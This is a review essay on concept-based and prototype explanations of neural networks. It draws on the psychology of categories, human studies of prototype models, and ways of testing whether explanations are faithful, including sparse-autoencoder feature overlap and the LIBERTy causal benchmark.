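Few would dispute that people explain things with concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) cite earlier research in which people preferred concept-based explanations to heatmaps and examples because those explanations resembled human reasoning. Some human explanations also have the form of a formula. In *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, the psychologist James Hampton (2024) recalls serving on a London jury in a case of receiving stolen goods. The judge gave the jury a rule that joined three concepts with AND: convict only if the accused had the property, someone had stolen it beforehand, and the accused knew it was stolen.

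Everyday words rarely have strict definitions. Hampton interviewed people in depth about eight category words and found that only half had features that could be necessary for membership. People could list relevant features but couldn't say which were defining. They also tend to overestimate how clearly common words are defined. The reasons someone gives for calling a thing a fruit may therefore be plausible but not faithful, which makes such explanations weak evidence of how people categorise.

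### Typical members and remembered examples

In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch and other psychologists argued that many everyday categories have typical and less typical members instead of a strict definition. Rosch and Mervis (1975) report that people can reliably rate how well something fits their idea of a category, and that these ratings predict how they perform in other tasks. They explained typicality by family resemblance, a score that counts how many members of the category have each of an item's features and adds up the counts. For example, in a group made up of a robin, a sparrow, a crow, a duck and a penguin, four birds fly, three perch in trees and two swim. The robin flies and perches, so it scores 4 + 3 = 7, while the penguin only swims and scores 2.

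Many categories also have unclear boundaries. In *Natural Categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) showed thirty students 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, and asked whether the first belonged to the second. The students answered in two sessions. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed with each other about in-between cases, such as bookends, and often changed their answers between sessions.

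But graded ratings don't prove that a category lacks a definition. In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) repeated Rosch's experiments with exactly defined categories, such as "odd number". People still rated some members as better examples than others (3 is a better odd number than 447), and they confirmed the better examples faster. They gave graded ratings even after saying that being odd is not a matter of degree. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that people may have a definition and, separately, a quick way of recognising members. In that case, typicality may reflect how people recognise members rather than how they define the category.

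Another possibility is that people store no summary of a category at all. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people compare a new case with the members they remember. In one of their tests, people learned to sort nine items with four features, each 1 or 0:

- group A: 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111,
- group B: 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000.

The most typical member of A would be 1111. The item 1110 shares three features with it and 1010 shares only two, so a prototype theory predicts that 1110 is easier to learn.

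Medin and Schaffer's model instead multiplies the similarity of two items by a factor below 1 for every feature on which they differ. It then adds up an item's similarities to all the members of each group. With a factor of 0.2, the item 1110 gets a total of 1.32 for A and 0.41 for B, so the model puts it in A with a probability of 1.32/(1.32 + 0.41) = 0.76. The item 1010 gets 1.42 and 0.13, for a probability of 0.92. The probability is lower for 1110 because it is one feature away from two members of B, whereas 1010 isn't that close to any. People did find 1010 easier. The result counts against a simple prototype theory, although having only nine items may have encouraged people to memorise them.

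People don't all use the same method either. Hampton describes research in which some learners tested hypotheses about a rule, others memorised examples and compared new items with them, and a third group learned nothing. Machery, a philosopher, concludes that no current theory of concepts, whether based on prototypes or on examples, explains all the findings. Hampton proposes that there are several kinds of concept. Legal and scientific terms have definitions, and many everyday words have prototypes. For words such as "fish", people may use both. They rate a whale as more typical of fish than its membership would suggest, because they defer to biology on membership but judge typicality by similarity.

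Machine-learning researchers use "prototype" both for remembered examples and for the central point of a category, which are rival ideas in psychology. ProtoPNet's prototypes are stored image patches, so they are closer to remembered examples. GLGExplainer's prototypes are closer to Rosch's, since each is a learned central point for a cluster. Psychological research gives some support to each design, but supports neither as a general account of human categories.

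### Which rules are easy to learn?

Psychologists studied logical rules before they studied prototypes. In the 1950s, Bruner, Goodnow and Austin showed students 81 pictures that varied in four ways and let them ask which ones belonged to a hidden category. According to Hampton, the students tended to discover AND rules most easily.

In *Learning and Memorization of Classifications*, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) compared rules more systematically. They divided eight objects with three either/or features into two groups of four. There are 70 ways to do this, but they fall into six types if we ignore which feature plays which role and which of its values counts as 1. The table illustrates each type with invented birds. As before, a formula's length counts every mention of a feature, including repeats.

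| Type | A bird belongs if it has ... | Length according to Feldman (2000) | Shortest possible length |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | a crest | 1 | 1 |
| II | a crest or a red belly, but not both | 4 | 4 |
| III | a crest and a red belly, or no crest and spotted wings | 6 | 4 |
| IV | at least two of the three marks | 6 | 5 |
| V | all three marks, or plain wings and at most one other mark | 6 | 6 |
| VI | one mark or all three | 10 | 10 |

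People learned type I fastest and type II next. Types III, IV and V were harder and about equally difficult, and type VI was the hardest. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning*, Feldman (2000) proposed that a category's difficulty is proportional to the length of the shortest formula for it. He tested this on 41 types of category, far more than anyone had tried before. The formula lengths for the original six types match this order of difficulty exactly.

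The match depends partly on formulas that weren't the shortest. Type III can be written as (crest ∧ red belly) ∨ (¬crest ∧ spotted wings), with length 4, and type IV as (crest ∧ red belly) ∨ (spotted wings ∧ (crest ∨ red belly)), with length 5. *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (Vigo, 2006) and *Complexity Minimization in Rule-Based Category Learning* (Lafond, Lacouture and Mineau, 2007) revised Feldman's lengths. With the correct lengths, type III should be as easy as type II, but in the classic experiment it was harder. Formula length still separates the easiest type from the hardest, but it predicts the order of the types in between less well.

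People don't always learn the types in the classic order. *Human Learning of Elemental Category Structures* (Kurtz, Levering and colleagues, 2013) reports eight experiments on when people learn type II, an either/or rule, faster than type IV. Type II was easier, equally easy or harder, depending on the conditions. One factor seems to be whether people put a rule into words.

Type IV is especially relevant to prototype explanations because it fits both descriptions. As a formula in disjunctive normal form, it is

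(crest ∧ red belly) ∨ (crest ∧ spotted wings) ∨ (red belly ∧ spotted wings).

But it is also a prototype category. The prototype is a bird with all three marks, and a bird belongs if it differs from the prototype in at most one mark. Hampton reports that people find it hard to discover a rule such as "at least two out of three", although they easily learn categories based on similarity to a central case. Converting such a category into an OR of ANDs may therefore make it harder for people to understand.

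All of these experiments measure how hard it is to work out a rule from examples. Someone who reads an explanation is given the rule, so the results are only indirect evidence of how easy a formula is to read.

### The trouble with striped apples

If concepts have prototypes, membership is often a matter of degree, and a theory has to say what AND does to degrees. Fuzzy set theory, in which membership can have any value from 0 to 1, usually takes the minimum. Suppose an odd-looking apple with stripes is an apple to degree 0.4 and striped to degree 0.9. Then

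$$c_{\text{striped apple}}(x) = \min\big(c_{\text{striped}}(x),\, c_{\text{apple}}(x)\big) = \min(0.9,\, 0.4) = 0.4$$

This rule implies that nothing can be a better example of a striped apple than it is of an apple. Osherson and Smith (1981), in *On the Adequacy of Prototype Theory as a Theory of Concepts*, objected that people would judge a striped apple to be a poor example of an apple but an excellent example of a striped apple.

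Smith and Osherson had relied on their own intuitions, so they followed up with an experiment, reported in *Conceptual Combination And Fuzzy Set Theory* (1982). They showed people pictures of 48 objects. Separate groups of 20 rated, on a ten-point scale, how well each object fitted an adjective, a noun or the two together. The table gives the average ratings for objects that clearly had the property, for three kinds of pair, each labelled with an example.

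| Kind of pair | Adjective | Noun | Both together | Minimum rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsliced apple | 8.71 | 7.25 | 8.65 | 7.25 |
| Red apple | 8.50 | 7.81 | 8.87 | 7.81 |
| Brown apple | 6.93 | 3.54 | 8.52 | 3.54 |

The minimum rule is too low every time, and for pairs such as "brown apple" it is too low by half the scale. Other rules also fail. After rescaling to values between 0 and 1, the product is 0.693 × 0.354 ≈ 0.25, which is lower still. On the original scale, the average is 5.2 and the maximum is 6.93, which are also too low.

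Douven (2021), in *Fuzzy concept combination*, compared all of the better-known fuzzy versions of AND with people's judgements. A short proof shows that the standard ones can't produce the brown-apple rating. They assume that combining a degree $a$ with complete membership leaves it at $a$, and that lowering one input never raises the result. It follows that

$$\text{AND}(a, b) \le \text{AND}(a, 1) = a,$$

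so the combination can't exceed either part.

Osherson and Smith also pointed out that the minimum rule mishandles contradictions. If something is an apple to degree 0.5, it is also "not an apple" to degree 0.5, so the rule makes it "an apple that is not an apple" to degree 0.5, when the right answer is 0.

Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, blame much of this on fuzzy logic rather than prototypes. They replace it with a method that considers every reasonable way of drawing a sharp boundary around a vague word. A statement's degree of truth depends on how many of these boundaries make it true. No boundary makes a thing both an apple and not an apple, so the contradiction correctly gets 0. But every boundary that makes something a striped apple also makes it an apple, so the original problem remains: a thing still can't be more of a striped apple than it is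 an apple.

Kamp and Partee also reply that typicality differs from membership. A brown apple is an untypical apple, but it is fully an apple, so its membership in "brown apple" doesn't have to exceed its membership in "apple". It is only more typical of "brown apple" than of "apple", which logic allows. This answers Smith and Osherson's experiment well, because the experiment asked people how good an example each object was.

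It doesn't work as well against Hampton's experiments, which asked people whether things belonged to a category at all. The limit in the table is the largest share of people who could agree with the combined statement if everyone followed the rules of logic.

| Connective | Answers about the parts | Combined statement | Limit | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | A lift is a vehicle: 54% | A lift is a machine that is also a vehicle | 54% | 82% |
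| NOT | A desk lamp is furniture: 80% | A desk lamp is a household appliance that is not furniture | 20% | 74% |
| OR | A mushroom is a fruit: 0%; a vegetable: 10% | A mushroom is a fruit or a vegetable | 10% | 50% |

Different people answered the simple and combined questions in the lift and desk lamp cases, so small differences could be due to chance, but these differences are large. Hampton explains them by proposing that people merge the features of two concepts instead of checking each concept separately. A pet fish inherits an owner from "pet" and gills from "fish", but loses the cuddliness of pets and the ocean habitat of fish. The merged features form a new prototype, which something can fit better than it fits either of the originals.

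Another possible explanation is that people apply AND correctly but understand "vehicle" more loosely in the longer sentence. Their reasoning would then be logical, but this would not help anyone who writes formulas, because a symbol in a formula must mean the same thing wherever it occurs.

GLGExplainer's hard assignment avoids the problem because the minimum, the product and the truth table all give the same answer when membership is always 0 or 1. But it also means that typicality, the main finding that prototype theory was developed to explain, has no effect on the formula.

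The method also avoids this difficulty by giving each piece only one concept, so AND never joins two concepts that apply to the same piece. "House ∧ grid" means that one part of the graph is a house and another is a grid, much as a basket may hold an apple and a pear. People have no trouble with that kind of AND. They have trouble when two concepts describe the same thing, which can also happen within a single symbol. "Red belly", for example, combines an adjective and a noun, and what counts as red depends on the noun. People call the European robin's breast red, although it is orange.

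### How many concepts can people use?

In the two logic papers, Azzolin and colleagues and Barbiero and colleagues cite Miller (1956), *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, to support their preference for short formulas. The psychologist George Miller reviewed experiments showing that people can reliably tell apart only about seven values of a single quality, such as the pitch of a tone, and can repeat back a list of only about seven items after hearing it once. Neither finding concerns people's preferences or logical rules. Readers also don't have to hold all of a formula in memory, because it is written down.

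Miller emphasised that the memory limit applies to chunks, groups that a person has learned to treat as one item. One man taught himself to recode strings of 0s and 1s into larger units and could then repeat about 40 digits. A chemist may treat "nitro group" as one item, while a layperson has to remember three atoms and how they are joined. Miller's paper is a reason to expect some limit on the length of explanations, but it doesn't show that the limit for a formula is nine concepts.

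Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this directly with 125 online workers. They looked at photographs of scenes, ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 listed concepts they could see, and predicted which of four classes a network had chosen. Each explanation scored a class as a weighted sum of concepts, and the program updated the scores as the workers ticked. A comparison group saw ten example pictures for each class instead of these explanations.

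| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the concepts present that workers noticed | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Correct predictions of the network's answer | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| Median time per picture | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |

More concepts made the workers slower and less thorough. Surprisingly, adding concepts hardly affected how often the ticked concepts led to the right prediction, and even the shortest explanations barely beat example pictures. The study used only photographs for which the correct concept labels would have led to the network's answer, so all wrong predictions in the concept groups came from workers whose ticks differed from the labels. The arithmetic was done for them, so their trouble was with understanding the concepts or finding them in the picture.

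Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, but their evidence for that number is mostly about preference. They showed workers how often explanations of different lengths were correct, then asked which length they would choose. Eight concepts got 28% of the votes, 16 got 33%, 32 got 21% and 64 got 6%, which leaves about 12% for four, the shortest option. People seem to dislike very long explanations, but most will accept a longer one if it is more often correct.

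By this standard, Barbiero and colleagues' formulas for birds, which average fewer than four concepts, are shorter than they need to be. Explanations with hundreds of symbols per class, such as VisionLogic's for ResNet-50, are far too long.

### Do people see what the network sees?

Even a short rule with familiar connectives doesn't explain a network to readers who misunderstand its symbols. There are reasons to expect such misunderstanding when the symbols are prototypes. Nauta and colleagues cite evidence that people judge similarity largely by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, often rely strongly on texture. Other studies found networks that favour shape or colour, so readers can't simply correct for one known bias.

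Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) measured the difference in *HIVE*, a set of tests of how well people understand visual explanations. (This is Sunnie Kim, not Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV.) Their studies involved 950 online workers. Two of the models HIVE covers, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, classify birds with prototypes. ProtoTree is a decision tree that checks at each step whether a certain prototype is present in the photograph. Every path through the tree is an AND of prototypes and negated prototypes, so ProtoTree combines prototypes with logical rules.

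The workers rated how similar each prototype was to the region the model had matched with it. For ProtoTree, their ratings were almost uncorrelated with the model's similarity scores (correlation 0.06). This may be partly because the model's scores vary so little. In an example that Elhadri and colleagues reproduce, the scores range only from 0.960 to 0.993, and such small differences are hard for anyone to match. But in the same example, the model also gives near-perfect scores to pairs that may look quite different to a person.

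The evidence on ProtoPNet is weaker than it may seem. HIVE reports rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52, neither statistically significant (p = 0.49 and 0.12), and concludes that there is a gap here too. But a negative correlation indicates agreement in this test, so −0.52 would be moderate agreement between people and the model. The p-values are consistent with only ten data points, so few that even real agreement could easily fail to reach significance.

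Workers could follow the logic of a decision tree, but they couldn't reliably tell whether its prototype-based conditions were true. On a simple practice tree, 86.5% of their answers were correct. With ProtoTree's own explanations, they correctly judged whether the model's prediction was right only 53.6% of the time, which isn't significantly better than guessing. In another task, they used the tree's last two steps to choose among four species and were right 33.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

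Workers also trusted the explanations too much, believing 62.8% of ProtoTree's wrong predictions and 53.6% of ProtoPNet's. Even so, they said they would give up explanations only for a model that was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, depending on the stakes.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise HIVE for asking people to rate similarity on a fine scale, which different people use differently. They also object to marking prototypes with rectangles, because a rectangle can include much more than the area that activates the prototype. Their study outlined that area more precisely and asked people to choose between two options, "both" or "none". It covered seven methods and three datasets: birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and their relatives. The table shows five of the methods.

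| Method | Prototypes that people found acceptable | Matches that people judged similar |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% |

TesNet, a relative of ProtoPNet, did best on both measures. People accepted nearly all of its prototypes as relevant parts of the animal or car, but they judged fewer than half of its matches to be similar. A prototype can therefore look clear on its own and still mislead people about what the network will match with it. This study avoided the main faults its authors found in HIVE and still found a large gap, so the gap is probably not just an effect of HIVE's design.

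ACE's score is surprising because people had picked the odd one out among its image segments 99% of the time in Ghorbani and colleagues' test. That test used different networks and pictures, and it also used a different question. To find the odd one out, a person only has to see that five pictures are more like each other than like the sixth, even if they don't consider any two of them similar.

Davoodi and colleagues also asked people to predict the model's answer from its ten most active prototypes. For ProtoPNet, 96.0% of the predictions were correct, even though people judged only 40.4% of its matches to be similar. People can predict an answer from an explanation without understanding its symbols. Here, each prototype came with the number of its class and a confidence level, so people could add up the votes without looking at the pictures. The test also included only photographs for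 which ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's answer, which was true of just 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds.

Research since then has not closed the gap, which Elhadri and colleagues describe as unresolved in their review of 53 papers on such models from 2019 to 2025. Of those papers, 45 propose new methods and only three mainly analyse existing models. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) illustrates why the evidence grows slowly. It reports prototypes 17% more similar to the input than those of the best competitor, but it relies on automatic measures because human ratings weren't feasible. Such measures need checking against people's judgements. In HIVE, automatic scores for heatmap quality had almost no correlation with workers' confidence in the predictions.

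*Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which includes a study with 54 participants, tries to repair prototypes that match several different things. It looks for separate groups among the patches that activate a prototype most strongly and splits the prototype accordingly. This could help with mixed symbols such as "wheel OR beak", although patches that the network represents similarly may still look different to a person.

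In *ProDG* (2026), participants chose between an explanation based on the classes the model activated most strongly and one based on random classes. They had some success, but a random explanation is easy to beat. The test in *DisParQ* (2026) is more demanding. Its 120 participants saw a prototype and a new picture with four marked regions, all identified by the model, and had to pick the region the model matched with the prototype. This measures whether people can extend a symbol to new cases as the model does, which they must do to apply a formula.

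Prototypes may help even people who interpret them somewhat differently from how the model uses them. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study of a program that drives a simulated racing car, with two groups of 25 people. The group shown prototypes of the situations behind the program's decisions anticipated its failures better than the group shown no explanation, but wasn't more confident overall. This is a more useful result than the misplaced trust in HIVE. But the second group saw no examples at all, so the benefit may have come simply from seeing typical situations, whether or not people's interpretation matched the program's use of them.

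## What does it take for an explanation to be faithful, and how is it tested?

Studies with people can show whether an explanation is clear, convincing or useful, but not whether it describes what the network computes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve any human judgement, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the network's reasoning would already understand the network and wouldn't need the explanation.

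They give the example of an imaginary program that answers questions about a text and highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with these highlights, because they would trust the answers that came with sensible-looking words. Yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the program reached its answers. If a program predicted that a defendant would reoffend and a judge took this kind of explanation seriously, the result could be worse than having no explanation.

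Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against judging faithfulness by correct answers, since an explanation has to account for the network's mistakes too. They don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation is simpler than the network and must lose some information. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given task or kind of input.

Researchers measure faithfulness in four main ways. They compare the explanation with the network's outputs on observed data, do the same on altered inputs, remove or insert concepts inside the network, or compare the explanation with a known causal effect.

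### Agreement on observed data

The simplest measure is fidelity. For a formula $\phi$ and a network $f$, it is

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\phi(c_i) = f(x_i)\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $c_i$ is its list of concept values, and the bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this measure relies on the assumption that two models give the same answers if and only if they reason in the same way. A formula that disagrees with the network can't fully describe it, so the assumption is right in that direction. It is wrong in the other direction, because two models can give the same answers by reasoning differently.

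Suppose a network sorts 100 photographs into 20 waterbirds and 80 landbirds. A formula for "waterbird" that is false for every photograph agrees with the network on the 80 landbirds, so its fidelity is 80%, even though it contains no concepts. One remedy is to measure agreement separately for each of the network's two answers and average the results. The formula agrees on 0% of the waterbirds and 100% of the landbirds, so it scores 50%, as would any formula that is always true or always false.

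A formula can also get a perfect score for the wrong reason. Suppose every waterbird in the photographs has webbed feet and water behind it, no landbird has either, and the network responds only to the water. The formula "webbed feet" then agrees with the network on all 100 photographs. Averaging over the two answers doesn't expose the problem, and neither does adding more photographs of the same kind. But the formula and the network disagree on every photograph of a duck on grass or a hen beside a pond. If all four combinations of feet and background are equally common, fidelity falls to 50%.

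### Agreement on altered inputs

Researchers who can't find ducks on grass can make them. If $x'_i$ is an altered version of a photograph and $c'_i$ is its new list of concept values, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\phi(c'_i) = f(x'_i)\big]$$

Retouching the webs out of a duck's feet changes the formula's answer but not the network's, so the formula fails.

Altering a concept to test an explanation works only if the alteration changes nothing else. Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE by covering a concept's pixels with a constant colour and measuring the network's accuracy. But a bird with a grey patch instead of a beak is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may change its answer because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because the beak is missing.

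*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews attempts to fix this. A test called ROAR retrains the network on pictures with parts deleted, so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar, but the retrained network isn't the one that needed explaining. A later test, ROAD, fills the gaps with estimated pixels because its designers found that the outline of a gap can reveal the class, as a beak-shaped hole shows the shape of the beak. The paper itself regenerates the whole input and compares the effect with that of deleting an equal number of randomly chosen items. All these fixes depend on how realistic the new input is, and a program that paints out webbed feet may also change the water around them.

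### Removing and inserting concepts inside the network

Another approach leaves the input alone and changes the network's internal values. Let $p$ be the network's score for its original answer, and let $T$ be the concepts that the explanation ranks highest. Two common measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\text{all}) - p(\text{all except } T) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(\text{all}) - p(T \text{ only})$$

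If the ranking is right, removing $T$ should lower the score a lot, and keeping only $T$ should lower it very little. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies both tests but measures accuracy instead of $p$. It compares the results with those for random sets of the same size, drawn from concepts that also contributed to the answer, because removing any ten useful concepts is likely to lower accuracy somewhat.

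*FACE* (2025) removes concepts one after another, starting with the most important. Its concept deletion score is the area above the resulting accuracy curve. If there are $K$ concepts and $A_k$ is the accuracy after removing the top $k$, the area is roughly

$$\text{C-Del} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{K+1} \sum_{k=0}^{K} A_k$$

Suppose accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 as three concepts are removed one at a time. The score is one minus the mean accuracy, or 1 − 0.425 = 0.575. A worse ranking of the same concepts might give accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, for a score of 0.4. Concept insertion instead starts from a blank representation, restores the most important concepts first and measures how quickly accuracy recovers.

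These curves are useful for comparing rankings. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) ran both tests five times on 100,000 photographs, with two ways of ranking the same concepts. Sobol scores, which measure how much of the variation in the output comes from each concept, did better than TCAV scores on both tests. But a curve based on accuracy doesn't change when the network switches from one wrong answer to another, a weakness Jacovi and Goldberg see in any test that relies on correct answers.

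*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) rejects deletion tests because it is unclear how to delete a concept, and because the altered activations may be ones that no real input produces. The usual method sets the concept's value to zero. But if the values for "red belly" run from 4 in birds without one to 6 in birds with one, "no red belly" corresponds to 4, and zero is a value the network has never encountered.

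Intervention tests can also mislead when a concept has the wrong name. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* notes that an intervention inside the model being explained shares its parameters with the explanation. In the waterbird example, a direction learned from photographs of webbed feet would probably point towards water, much as the direction for CEOs picked out pinstripes. Removing that direction would ruin the network's answers, and the test would seem to confirm that the network relies on feet, even though the direction represented water.

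### Shared features in a model's reasoning

Deleting a concept still provides information that its presence alone doesn't. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models use the same internal concepts when they write out their reasoning before answering as when they answer directly, and whether those concepts affect the answer.

Wang and colleagues gave five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters four sets of questions: mathematical word problems (GSM8K), logic puzzles (LogiQA) and two sets of science questions (OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy). Each model answered every question both ways, and they kept the cases in which the two answers matched. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at the answer position into features, which they treated as concepts.

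Let $S_{pred}$ be the features active in the direct answer and $S_{cot}$ those active after written reasoning. One of their three measures of overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number active in at least one of the two cases:

$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{|S_{pred} \cap S_{cot}|}{|S_{pred} \cup S_{cot}|}$$

For the model Qwen3-8B on LogiQA, each set had 100 features and an average of 61 were shared, which gives about 61/139 = 0.44. To measure the causal effect, they subtracted the shared features' contribution from the activations $r$ of the direct answer and recorded how far the probability of the answer $\hat y$ fell:

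$$\Delta p = P(\hat y \mid r) - P(\hat y \mid r')$$

Here $r'$ stands for the activations without the shared features.

Overlap was at most weakly correlated with the causal effect, with average correlations ranging from −0.02 to 0.22 across combinations of model, dataset and overlap measure. Wang and colleagues also split the cases at the median of each quantity, using an overlap measure that accounts for the strength of the features. Of the cases with high overlap, 54% had a large causal effect, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the two were unrelated. Overlap therefore didn't reliably indicate whether the shared features mattered.

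The effect varied widely. Removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability by 0.92 on average for Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, but by only 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. As a control, Wang and colleagues removed random features that were active only in the direct answer. In the Qwen case this lowered the probability by 0.18, so the shared features clearly mattered more there.

The control is less convincing for Llama. On OpenbookQA, removing shared features lowered the probability by 0.28, and removing random ones lowered it by 0.15. The second drop is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' description of the controls as close to zero. The random sets were also supposed to be as large as the shared set, but for Llama on LogiQA there were 13.4 shared features on average and only 4.2 others to draw from.

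They also tried keeping the shared features and deleting everything else. On a scale where 0 corresponds to a blank representation and 1 to the original probability, the shared features alone averaged 1.05, compared with 0.45 for random sets. The results for random sets again differed between models. They scored at most 0.14 in the Qwen models but more than 0.9 in Llama, where almost any selection was enough.

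It is also unclear whether shared features matter because they are shared. Removing the same number of the strongest features had about the same effect, and the two sets may be mostly the same features. A large effect from removing features also does not show that the written reasoning is faithful, since some of the influential features corresponded to nothing in the text.

### Comparison with a known causal effect

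All the tests so far lack a correct answer with which to compare the explanation. A causal effect can supply one. For a text $x$ and a version $x'$ in which one concept has changed from $c$ to $c'$, the individual causal concept effect is

$$\text{ICaCE}_f(x, c \to c') = f(x') - f(x)$$

where $f$ now gives a probability for each class. The average over the whole population is the causal concept effect:

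$$\text{CaCE}_f(c \to c') = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C = c')] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C = c)]$$

The symbol $do$ means setting the concept to a value instead of selecting cases that already have it. In the waterbird photographs, selecting birds with webbed feet always changes the network's answer, but giving a bird webbed feet never does.

The difficulty is obtaining $x'$. An earlier benchmark, CEBaB, paid people to rewrite restaurant reviews with one concept changed. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, instead built small artificial worlds in which they know what causes what. For each world, they wrote a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that calculate every concept from its causes and random noise. A language model, GPT-4o, then turns the concept values into text.

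One of these worlds contains nurses at risk of violence at work. The equation for a nurse's department is

$$D = \text{round}(0.5\,G + 0.4\,R + 0.4 + \varepsilon_D)$$

$G$ is gender (0 for female, 1 for male), $R$ is a code for race, and $\varepsilon_D$ is noise. The result is a code from 0 to 3, in which 1 means intensive care and 2 means psychiatry. Take a male nurse with $R = 0$ and $\varepsilon_D = 0.7$. His sum is 1.6, which rounds to 2, so he works in psychiatry. To produce his counterpart, Toker and colleagues:

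1. keep all the noise values fixed,
2. set the gender to female,
3. recalculate every concept that depends on gender and have GPT-4o write a new text.

The department's sum is now 1.1, so the female nurse works in intensive care. Of everything the equations cover, the two texts differ only in gender and its effects.

A language model might still write an entirely different story for the second text. GPT-4o is therefore given the same outline and the same invented personal facts for both texts, with random word choice turned off. The effect $f(x') - f(x)$ is then exact for that pair of texts.

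The benchmark contains three datasets:

| Dataset | Kind of text | What the model predicts | Pairs | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview between a nurse and a personnel officer | No violence, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 | 351 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | The disease behind the symptoms | 932 | 311 |
| CV screening | Applicant's personal statement | The applicant's quality | 998 | 313 |

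Toker and colleagues explained five language models, all from 2024 or earlier. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5 on the texts, and used Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o without further training.

They scored explanations in two ways. Error distance measures how far the estimated effects are from the true ones. Order-faithfulness only asks whether the explanation puts the effects in the right order, so it also suits methods whose scores have no natural scale. For two concept changes $a$ and $b$ and an explanation $M$, it is the share of classes $y$ for which

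$$\text{sign}\big(\text{ICaCE}_y(a) - \text{ICaCE}_y(b)\big) = \text{sign}\big(M_y(a) - M_y(b)\big)$$

Suppose changing a nurse's gender shifts the probabilities of no, verbal and physical violence by (0.1, 0.2, −0.3), and changing the age shifts them by (0.2, −0.1, −0.1). Subtracting the age shifts from the gender shifts gives (−0.1, 0.3, −0.2). Suppose an explanation estimates the shifts as (0, 0.1, −0.1) for gender and (0.3, 0, −0.3) for age. The same subtraction then gives (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2). Two of the three signs match, so order-faithfulness is 0.67. Random guessing would give about 0.5.

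### Which explanations came closest

The best methods used matching. To estimate the effect of changing a nurse's gender, they find the three most similar texts about nurses of the other gender and compare the model's outputs. The methods differ in how they define similarity. The table shows averages over the datasets and models.

| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
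|---|---|---|
| Matching with a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with an untuned DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the activations (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

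The winning method uses a DeBERTa network trained to predict the same classes. It reached an order-faithfulness of 0.88 when explaining another trained DeBERTa, but only 0.70 when explaining GPT-4o. Part of its success may therefore come from resembling some of the models it explained.

Rewriting by a language model did better than matching on CEBaB, but on LIBERTy it ordered the effects no better than chance. Toker and colleagues suggest that it did well on CEBaB because people wrote the reference texts, and language models edit much as people do. In LIBERTy, a rewritten text has to follow equations that the rewriting model is not given, whereas matching uses texts that those equations produced. The comparison also slightly underrates rewriting, because Toker and colleagues used a prompt they describe as the best of four, although a different one scored better on both measures in their own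 trial.

The eighth method, ConceptSHAP combined with TCAV directions, ranks concepts only for a model as a whole. Toker and colleagues compared such rankings for three selected pairs of model and dataset, and every method missed at least one of the three most influential concepts. For Qwen-2.5 on the nurse dataset, those concepts were gender, department and age, and the method that came closest named seniority instead of department.

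The causal effects that matter here are effects on the model, which can differ from effects in the artificial world. Age has a large effect on violence in the nurses' world (1.15 on Toker and colleagues' scale) but a small one on GPT-4o's predictions (0.30), so a faithful explanation of GPT-4o should give age a small role. For the same reason, it doesn't matter much that the equations only roughly describe real hospitals.

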